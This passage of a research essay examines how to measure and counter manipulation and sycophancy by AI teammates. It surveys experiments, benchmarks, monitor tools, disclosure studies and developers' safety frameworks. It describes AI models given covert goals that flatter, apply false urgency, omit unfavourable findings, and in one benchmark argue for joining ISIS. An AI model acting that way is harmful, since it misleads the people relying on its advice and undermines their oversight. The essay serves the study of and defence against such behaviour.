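The table uses an invented example to show why a study needs both. It covers 100 disagreements, first with one model and then with a more persuasive model that gives the same answers.

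| | First model | More persuasive model |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong, AI right (60 cases): switched | 45 (0.75) | 54 (0.90) |
| Began right, AI wrong (40 cases): held firm | 16 (0.40) | 10 (0.25) |
| Right in the end, out of 100 | 61 | 64 |

The second model talked 30 people out of a right answer, up from 24 with the first. A company that looked only at accuracy would miss this and prefer the second model, because people made 3 more correct decisions with it.

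People did not get better at judging the advice, either. They followed the first model in 75% of cases when it was right and 60% when it was wrong. With the second model, the figures rose to 90% and 75%, so the gap stayed at 15 percentage points. Accuracy rose only because the AI was right in most of these disagreements. If it had been right in 40 of them and wrong in 60, the same rates would have produced 54 correct decisions with the first model and 51 with the second. A covert goal could lower accuracy in this way on exactly the questions where the goal and the evidence conflict.

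*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data. Adding written explanations made people's reliance more appropriate overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

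Schemmer and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. This raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). The gap between how often participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 1 point to about 8. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement.

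However, the two rates exclude cases where the AI agrees with the person, so they miss most of the harm that sycophancy does. If the product manager wrongly favours a launch and the AI tells him he is right, neither rate changes. Researchers should therefore also record how confident people are in their answers, and check whether the AI makes them surer of wrong answers they already held.

Asking people for a first answer may also change the influence that researchers are trying to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that asking discourages people from simply anchoring on the AI's recommendation. That makes it good practice for a team, but researchers who always ask may underestimate the AI's influence on teams that never do.

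### Telling manipulation from good advice

Reliance rates measure how much an AI influences people, but not how it does so. Manipulative propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, needs its own measure because it predicted efficacy poorly in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. Suppose one model uses manipulative tactics in 30% of its messages, and 1 in 100 of those messages changes a decision. Another uses them in 3% of its messages, and 1 in 10 of those changes a decision. Both change 3 decisions per 1,000 messages, so they would score the same on a test of efficacy alone, although the first tries to manipulate people ten times as often. The second would look ten times safer on a test of propensity alone, even though it changes just as many decisions.

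Good advice and manipulation can both change people's minds, so an experiment to tell them apart has to vary the conditions under which the AI gives advice. Researchers can independently set whether the AI is right, whether it has a covert goal and whether it may use particular tactics, which gives eight combinations.

An honest AI must sometimes be wrong in the experiment too. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether people did worse because an AI had a covert goal or because its advice was wrong. They could give the honest AI an out-of-date test log, so that it recommends the wrong answer in good faith. For the same reason, the covert goal should sometimes favour the right answer.

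The effects of tactics are harder to interpret. Suppose false urgency makes people adopt the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether the answer is right or wrong. One would expect this pattern from influence that bypasses reasoning, but it doesn't prove manipulation on its own, because the ordinary explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also made people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, by similar amounts. To identify manipulation, researchers would still have to look at what the AI wrote.

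They would also have to look at what the AI left out, which requires the source documents as well as the conversation. In the launch case, an AI that picked six of the nine findings at random would pick the six favourable ones once in 84 tries on average. But an honest AI would pick the most important findings, and these might all favour launching. Reversing the AI's goal over many decisions, as in the test for intent, would help show whether its selection was honest.

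### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark can test a model in an afternoon without exposing anyone to manipulation. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and used other models to check the answers for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own interests. The six patterns include flattery, favouring the developer's products and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it). On average, 48% of conversations contained the pattern the prompt tested for.

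Sneaking was the most common behaviour in DarkBench, at 79% of conversations, and is probably the most relevant to a team that relies on an AI's summaries. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the percentages don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. They found sycophancy in 13% of conversations, whereas the models in the study based on Reddit posts affirmed people's questionable behaviour about half the time. The two studies used different models, prompts and definitions, so neither figure is the true rate of sycophancy. The models in DarkBench are also at least two years old.

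Another limitation of the benchmark is that Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the effects of chatbots' system prompts, because companies keep them private. An operator who wanted to give a chatbot a covert goal would probably put it in the system prompt. A company that wants to know how its AI teammate behaves therefore has to test the version its staff use, with the same instructions and documents.

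*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model tries to persuade. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval uses 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence. One model is told to persuade a second, which plays a person who disagrees, and a third judges whether the first model's latest message tries to persuade. Many models often tried even on harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS.

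Kowal and colleagues count failed attempts because a message that doesn't persuade one person might still persuade another. This is sensible when testing for terrorist recruitment, which a model should not attempt at all. It is less useful for a teammate, whose job includes arguing for its recommendations, because the paper's definition of an attempt covers honest arguments as well as manipulative ones. Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that obeying an explicit instruction is different from slowly building someone's trust or sabotaging decisions while acting as an assistant.

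Developers can also train models to do well on a benchmark, as Kran and colleagues recommend doing with DarkBench to remove dark patterns. That may improve the models, but their scores would then be weak evidence of how they behave in situations the benchmark does not contain. Williams and colleagues had already found that a model that misled only a few susceptible users could look normal on standard tests.

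### Simulated users

A benchmark's prompts can't respond to what a model says, so some researchers have one language model try to influence another that plays a person. This is inexpensive and avoids manipulating real people, but the results apply to people only if the simulated person reacts as a real one would.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with the people in an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, fifty participants saw the beginnings of an AI's answers and chose whether to use each answer or look it up themselves. Their choices depended heavily on how certain the AI sounded. With college mathematics, for example, they relied on it 90.1% of the time when it sounded sure and 14.6% when it sounded doubtful.

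The simulated users varied widely. One small model never relied on the AI, and another relied on it at least 66% of the time in every condition. In a second version of the test, which used the probabilities models gave each option, the closest model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its error on the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, was 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of only 4.6 points.

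A simulation may still be useful for deciding what to test on people. One larger model ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.87), although its rates were off by 30.9 points. Wang and Hu caution that this result does not establish that such models can screen conditions reliably. They tested openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the largest current models might do better.

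Simulated users have also misrepresented real ones in tests of AI agents. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents completed none of the hardest tasks with simulated users but 30.8% of them with real Americans. On some easier tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and only 39.0% with real ones. The errors went in both directions, so no single correction would fix them.

Simulated users can also change how the model under test behaves. When given a covert goal, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because the simulated participants interacted with the model differently. They had given these participants set levels of expertise and resistance, and a participant who resists in every message may provoke more pressure than one who is half convinced.

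### Who judges the transcripts

Most of these studies use a language model to decide whether a message is manipulative, because reading thousands of conversations would take people too long. Researchers then check the model against human raters with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For DarkBench, the three judging models had overall kappas of 0.70 to 0.75 with human raters, which is fairly good. For sycophancy alone, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.73, depending on the judging model. The Gemini judge was also more lenient than the others when Gemini models favoured their developer's products. Using judges from several companies makes this kind of bias easier to see.

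Low agreement is not always the judge's fault, because people also disagree about manipulation. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers rated 24 model outputs from creative collaborations. Their kappa was 0.630 for policing the user's tone but only 0.111 for sycophancy. The sycophancy figure is low partly because they marked nearly every output as sycophantic, and kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each say "yes" 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance, so even 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. Studies should therefore also report the raw percentage of agreement.

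The disagreement in the Google DeepMind study is harder to explain away. On a small sample of difficult cases, experts agreed with lay raters no better than chance, and with the judging model only slightly better (0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a more stable idea of manipulation, but 0.15 is too low to be strong evidence of that.

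Training the raters may help them agree. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) had people look for dark patterns on the websites of companies that sell personal data. Their kappa rose from 0.52 on the first set of sites to 0.74 on the next, after they discussed why they had disagreed. Websites are easier to judge than conversations, where the same sentence may be a fair warning or an appeal to fear, depending on the facts. Raters of an AI teammate would therefore need to see the evidence it had. They also should not know whether it had a covert goal.

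### Deceiving people in order to study deception

Only studies with human participants can show whether an AI changes people's decisions. Researchers who study covert goals have to mislead participants, because a goal is no longer covert once they know about it. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an internal ethics board chaired by independent academics. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and a text, and required participants to take a quiz to confirm they had understood. Kowal and colleagues mention a less careful example, an undisclosed persuasion study on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which raised severe ethical concerns.

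Employees studied at work need more protection than strangers in an online study. An employee may not feel free to refuse when her employer wants her to take part. An explanation after the study can correct a false belief about an invented investment fund, but it may not repair her relationship with a colleague whom the AI led her to distrust. She may also keep working with the same AI after the study ends.

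One solution is to ask for general consent. Participants would agree that the AI may sometimes give wrong or one-sided advice, and would be told when it did so only after the study. This warning would probably make them more suspicious, and the study would then underestimate the AI's influence, but that bias is acceptable if it allows participants to consent.

Researchers should keep deliberate deception out of live decisions, because customers have not consented to the consequences. They can still study live work by recording people's first judgements and waiting for the AI to make its own mistakes. Managers should not see how individuals scored. Afterwards, researchers should explain the study to the whole team together and identify any dispute the AI caused.

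### A study of standing teams

A study that met these requirements could recruit existing teams of five and give them five realistic practice decisions a week for six weeks. Each decision would come with a file of documents that supports one answer. The researchers would randomly assign each team to one of four conditions:

- no AI;
- an honest AI;
- an AI with a covert goal that may not state falsehoods or use listed tactics;
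- an AI with a covert goal that may use tactics such as flattery and false urgency.

The AI would remember earlier sessions so it could learn what persuades each person. In the first two weeks, it would be honest in all three AI conditions and could earn the team's trust. Over the next four weeks, it would recommend the wrong answer in 5 of the 20 decisions. In the covert conditions, its goal would favour those wrong answers. In the honest condition, it would get a misleading file for the same five decisions. Teams would learn the correct answers only after two weeks, since feedback at work is usually slow.

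| When | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Before the AI contributes | Each member's private answer and confidence |
| After its advice, before discussion | The same again, and whether she opened the source documents |
| After discussion | The same again, and the team's decision |
| Three months later | Answers to the same cases, and trust in the AI and in each colleague |

The middle judgement separates the AI's direct influence on the designer from the influence that reaches her through the product manager. Teams without an AI would record this judgement after the same amount of reading time. The main outcome would be relative self-reliance after discussion, meaning how often people who began with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. The researchers would also report relative AI reliance, the accuracy of team decisions, manipulative tactics and omitted findings. A few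 extra decisions without a first judgement would show whether asking for one changed the results.

The difficulty is getting enough teams. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in self-reliance from 0.40 with the honest AI to 0.25 with a covert one. Each team provides 15 observations if it has five members, the AI makes five wrong recommendations, and 60% of members start with the right answer. If every observation were independent, the researchers would need about 150 per condition, or ten teams.

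But teammates listen to one another, so their answers are not independent. If m is the number of observations per team and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same team, the required number of observations grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 15 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 3.8, so the study needs 38 teams per condition, or 152 teams and 760 people in all. By comparison, the five-week study of students had 17 teams, and *Learning to Lie* had 25.

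Collecting more data from each team would barely help. If the AI were wrong twice as often, the study would still need 34 teams per condition, and at least 30 however long it ran. The AI can therefore be wrong fairly rarely, as a useful adviser would be, without the study losing much precision. A lower correlation would help much more. With ρ = 0.05, 17 teams per condition would be enough, so a small pilot study to estimate ρ would be worthwhile.

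Researchers could also use fewer teams by giving each one an honest AI for half of the study and a covert one for the other half, in random order, and comparing the two halves. However, a team that caught the AI misleading it in the first half would probably distrust the honest one in the second.

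## Safeguards in the model, the interface and the team's procedure

The two reliance rates are also a way to judge safeguards. A good safeguard makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them less willing to follow right advice. Most experiments on safeguards have measured only whether people moved less towards the AI's position, so they cannot show whether people also became less willing to follow right advice.

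### Training against sycophancy and manipulative tactics

Training against sycophancy has to undo something that ordinary training encourages. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a reward model (the program that learns to predict people's ratings) can learn from biased raters that agreement is good, and further training then amplifies the bias. An invented example shows how. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct reply and a wrong one that agrees with the user, and raters prefer the agreeable reply 55% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, and a number β sets how strict the limit is. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the odds of the agreeable reply become

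(0.55/0.45)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, a slight preference among raters leads to an 88% chance of a wrong but agreeable reply, or odds of about 7.4 to 1.

One safeguard is to train the model to give the same answer whether or not the user states a preference. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) does this with pairs of questions. The first might ask for the sum of 2 and 2, and the second might ask the same thing but add that the user likes the answer 5. The model learns to answer the second question as it answered the first. The researchers then count how often the model picks an answer the user suggested, and they check its accuracy on questions without a suggestion.

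A model that defers less to users may also become stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt an answer suggested by a user with how often they adopt the same answer from a more credible source. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the more credible source's 27% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much safer on the user's suggestions alone, but the more credible source raised its rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Among the other models too, those that deferred less to users were less willing to revise their answers for good reason.

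An AI that rarely changes its recommendations might score well on a test of sycophancy, yet still recommend launching on Monday after the designer in the launch case reports that the app crashes on her old phone. Developers should therefore be suspicious of any training that makes an AI less likely to change its recommendation both under pressure and in response to new evidence.

Training can also target manipulative language. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told models to write propaganda and used a detector to look for techniques such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. Further training significantly reduced the models' tendency to write such material. The most effective method was ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies, making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely in a single step.

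This would help with a teammate that frightens or shames people, but it would do little about an AI that calmly reports six true findings and leaves out three others. It could also replace one kind of manipulation with another that is harder to detect, as happened in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Published rules of behaviour

Some developers publish rules for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Akbulut and colleagues note that several companies now refer to harmful manipulation, or related ideas, in their public documents. Customers and auditors can compare a model's behaviour with published rules. It is also harder for a developer to excuse a covert goal as a design choice when its rules are public.

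A model may not follow a rule it is given, however. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal sometimes used manipulative tactics despite an instruction in its prompt not to deceive people. Rules that a developer builds into training may work better. To find out, researchers would have to compare versions of a model trained with and without the rule, in conversations with people. A requirement to report the main findings against every recommendation would also be easy to check, whereas people could disagree about whether a ban on manipulation covers selective evidence.

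### Shorter messages, stated uncertainty and sources

An interface can limit how much an AI writes and how fast. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting the AI to messages of human length at human speed removed its lead over coached debaters. A team that imposed such a limit would face less pressure from the AI but would also get less information. It might be better for the AI to send a short message and put the full analysis in a linked document, although the experiments did not test this.

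The Rel-A.I. experiment showed that people rely much less on an AI that sounds doubtful. This protects them only if the AI sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. An AI with a covert goal could express doubt about the findings it wants the team to ignore.

Sources help people who open them, but for everyone else they may only make a misleading argument more credible, as they sometimes did in the debates between models.

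### Labels and disclosed goals

Telling people that an AI wrote something has little effect on how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, support in that group changed about as much as in the group that saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

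Some studies have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. People may rate an argument as weak and still change their minds because of it, which could explain part of the disagreement among studies.

Disclosing the AI's goal works better than only labeling it as an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. The third saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

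| Notice | Change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The study was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. A team also knows which of its members is an AI. A label might be more useful on text that a colleague passes on, such as the product manager's message that the AI has edited, because the designer would then know that two apparently separate opinions have one source.

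The card told people things they could not have guessed. Afterwards they were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more in their own minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot say which part of the card was responsible. Disclosing the position alone might have had less effect than quoting an instruction to conceal it, because such an instruction makes any speaker look bad. A brief notice may also be too weak. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the AI's influence.

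Disclosure also harms the company that makes it. People who saw the card rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company with a covert goal therefore has good reason not to disclose it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a dishonestly written disclosure can mislead people, and they want such statements to be binding and open to audit. They also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to the notice, which would happen quickly in a team that saw it every day. And if the model picked up the bias in training, there may be no instruction for the company to disclose.

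### A second model that watches the first

If nobody discloses an AI's goal, another model can look for signs of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a tool that reads an AI's replies as they arrive, names any manipulative tactics, highlights the words involved and explains what hidden incentive they might serve. In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. People who had the tool moved 78% less towards that aim than people who did not.

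The tool also made people see the advice as less actionable and the AI as less reliable. That was the right response in this experiment, because every adviser was manipulative. To find out whether the tool also puts people off good advice, the researchers would have to give some participants an honest adviser. The researchers also chose the hidden aim, whereas a tool used in a workplace would have to identify an unknown one.

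In early interviews, 12 users of such a tool read the short tags under the AI's messages and sometimes opened them for an explanation. They rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic and incentive so far, and they found the amount of information overwhelming.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar tool, which delivers its warnings through an animated dog. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of manipulative moves. Participants without help complied with 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them toward, while those warned at the moment of each move complied with 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response complied with 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

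The warnings did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. When the manipulation was sycophantic, participants flagged only 4% of the messages and followed the chatbot's advice 77% of the time. A team therefore shouldn't judge warnings like these by whether its members feel more alert.

Walsh recommends that companies run "judge agents", models that criticise the output of other models, instead of leaving oversight to whoever asks a question. His article reports no test of them; the closest evidence comes from the two warning tools. Like a human rater, a judge would need the source documents to detect omissions. It should probably also come from a different developer, so that it does not share the first model's mistakes. People can also trust the judge too much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite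 research in which a mistaken monitor turned people away from accurate information.

### Teaching people to recognise tactics

Walsh also advises companies to train employees to recognise an AI's persuasive tactics. Most of the evidence for such training comes from research on misinformation. In inoculation, people see weakened examples of manipulation in advance so that they can recognise the real thing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything.

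However, recognising a tactic does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In another five studies, with 7,286 people in all, inoculating people against emotional manipulation helped them recognise it, but it helped them judge what was true only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. In one experiment on shopping assistants, people who noticed that the assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted product. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed some of their participants on manipulative tactics before the conversation, but this did not significantly reduce compliance.

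Manipulation may be harder to spot in a conversation than in a misleading post, because useful and manipulative messages are mixed and the reader is also trying to get work done. Training people to recognise tactics would also not prepare the launch team for a polite but selective summary. Learning to ask what the AI has read but not mentioned would help them more.

### Committing to an answer first

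Procedures can protect people who do not notice that anything is wrong. A simple one is to have each person write down a judgement before the AI contributes. In the calculation with stubborn team members, this kept the group's final mean at 0.48 instead of 0.69.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. It can withhold the AI's answer until a person has given her own, or make her explain why the answer might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. People often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, so staff with a deadline have a reason to enter anything that lets them continue.

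The benefit is also unreliable. In a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and reports of "alert fatigue" among doctors. Few of these studies involved an AI that argued back over many messages.

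A first judgement also helps little if the person has nothing to base it on. If the five people in the launch case vote before reading anything, they may become attached to a guess.

### An AI that argues the other side

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured option whatever she thinks of it. The job is unpleasant, and a person who doesn't believe her own arguments may not make them well. An AI can take on the role without risking its standing with colleagues.

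Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 120 groups, most of them with three people. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from a program called RiskComp before the group discussed the case. In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as devil's advocate. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's view, and either posed three questions at the start or replied to people throughout.

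Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because if the four comparisons were independent and no version had any effect, at least one result this strong would still appear about 18% of the time (1 − 0.953⁴). No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which is the effect a team would most want.

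The successful version also made the work less pleasant. People in those groups rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups with no devil's advocate. They also rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition rated theirs, although their groups were the most accurate. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated itself until people stopped listening, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A current model would probably argue better, but an AI teammate could also argue back, which RiskComp couldn't do because it only gave predictions.

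A devil's advocate may be more useful if it speaks only when a group needs it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a model scored each moment of the discussion from 0 to 100 for how much an intervention would help, and the facilitator wrote only if the score was above 70. Fast agreement without objections raised the score for an opposing argument. The facilitator improved groups' decisions, but it also had other tasks, so the opposing arguments may explain only part of the improvement.

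The facilitator was equally effective whether it wrote to everyone or to each person privately, with 26 of 46 groups choosing correctly in both cases. People preferred the public version, and some disliked that the private one gave each member different messages. A team could therefore require its AI to make every argument in the shared chat, probably without making it much less effective. This would prevent the private message that exploits the designer's embarrassment.

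An opposing AI can also support a person who already disagrees. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group with unequal power said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision came out the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tests a system that lets the dissenter send objections privately to the AI, which works them into its own messages so that nobody else knows whose they are. This often reduced participants' psychological safety and satisfaction, even though it hid the dissenter's identity. A team worried about covert influence should also want to know where an argument came from, and this system hides that.

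### Checking outside the chat

Asking an AI whether it is sure is a poor test of its answer, because it may abandon a right answer or defend a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which chat models abandoned a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions when a user merely expressed doubt, depending on the model and the wording. GPT-4, by contrast, often defended its answers when the consultants questioned it.

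Walsh therefore advises people to check facts outside the chat. This works well for false claims, because the designer can open the test log and see that nobody tested older phones. It works badly for omissions if she starts from the AI's summary, because she could follow all six links, confirm every finding and become more confident in a one-sided case. She has to start from the documents to find what the summary left out.

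### The launch meeting with three safeguards

Suppose the launch team adopts three safeguards: written first judgements, disclosure of the AI's purpose, and a check that starts from the documents. Each of the nine findings is in a separate document.

On Wednesday, before anyone opens the AI's summary, each of the five people receives a different document chosen at random. They read it, write down its main finding and give a provisional view on the launch. Each view then has some basis, even if it is only one document, and it can't have come from the AI.

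The supplier must also write a short statement saying whom the AI serves, what the supplier has instructed it to favour and what the supplier gains from the decision. If the supplier answers honestly, the team learns about the fee and the instruction and can treat the summary as one side's case, but a false statement may do harm by reassuring everyone.

On Thursday, each person looks for her own finding in the summary. The AI reported six of the nine, so the chance that all five documents are among those six is

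C(6,5)/C(9,5) = 6/126,

or about 5%. (C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.) The chance that at least one person discovers an omission is therefore 95%. If only two people did the check, it would be 58%.

This check would reveal the same gap whether the AI left something out because of the supplier's fee, an outsider's instruction or a tendency to please the product manager. It works only if the team has all nine documents, so if the AI also manages the folder, a person should choose the documents from the original records.

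A finding may be missing from the summary just because it is unimportant. If the designer discovers that the summary omits the document about older phones, the team should read that document and ask an engineer how many customers use such phones, instead of asking the AI to explain the omission. Each person then votes again in private, and the team can compare the votes with Wednesday's. The whole procedure requires each person to read one document and write for a few minutes, which takes much less time than reading all nine.

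If the AI had omitted only one finding, five randomly chosen documents would include it only 56% of the time (5/9). The team might want to assign the documents on the riskiest subjects deliberately and choose only the rest at random.

### What restraint costs

Safeguards could lead a team to disregard good advice. The chatbot in the disclosure experiment argued with facts and evidence, and disclosing its instructions halved its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test whether people discounted its weak arguments more than its strong ones. If people discounted all of them equally, the same disclosure would also reduce the influence of a useful adviser.

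The size of that loss depends on how often the AI is right. In the earlier invented example of 100 disagreements, people followed the first model's advice 75% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. The table shows how many final decisions would be right.

| | AI right in 60 of the 100 | AI right in 40 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 61 | 54 |
| People follow all advice half as often | 50.5 | 57 |
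| People follow only wrong advice half as often | 73 | 72 |

With a safeguard that weakens all of the AI's influence, the team makes about 10 fewer right decisions when the AI is usually right and 3 more when it is usually wrong. A selective safeguard helps in both cases.

Supporters of safeguards can reply that they want to limit only influence that depends on concealment or pressure. Extra scrutiny should weaken that kind of influence much more than it weakens good advice. This is a good answer in principle, but it assumes that people have the time and knowledge to scrutinise the evidence. A tired team that sees a warning may just ignore the AI, even when the AI is right about a serious fault.

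The reply is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. General warnings and length limits can weaken sound arguments along with bad ones, so a company should test them with an honest AI as well as a manipulative one. But an AI required to disclose the supplier's fee, argue in the shared chat and report all nine findings could still make its strongest case for launching on Monday.

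## Company thresholds and law

A team can check an AI's summary against the documents, but it usually cannot see how the developer trained the model or what the supplier told it to do. The developers' own safety rules and the law have to cover what the team cannot see. Several developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Google's framework includes manipulation, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic's sets no threshold for persuasion or manipulation.

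### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model at such a level could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes settings, and if additional harm "at severe scale" can reasonably be expected compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

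This definition leaves out most of what could go wrong in a team. One bad product launch, for example, is not harm at severe scale. Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that somebody uses the model to do harm, so a habit of flattery that a model picked up in training would not count. The framework has a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, which Google has not yet defined for manipulation.

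If a model reaches the level, Google must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, an argument that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the argument before Google releases the model. This body may consider whether a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Google also recommends protecting the model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the stricter security it wants for models that can automate AI research. Google reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

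The test behind the threshold is the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, which expands on results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google concluded then that the model had not reached the critical level, although it strongly influenced people in the finance task. Both findings can be right, because a large effect on choices between imaginary funds does not establish that anyone could use the model to cause severe harm. But the framework gives no figure that would trigger the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close Gemini 3 Pro came. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, similarly criticises the whole framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

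### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, but the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

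OpenAI gave three reasons for the change. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, many of its risks needed society-wide solutions (such as standards for showing where content came from), and other company rules already dealt with it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists those rules: the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails, but severity is a likely candidate. If an AI's bad advice cost each team $10,000, the AI would have to mislead 20 million teams to do $200 billion of damage. Measurability is a weaker objection now than it was in April 2025, because Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured AI persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations.

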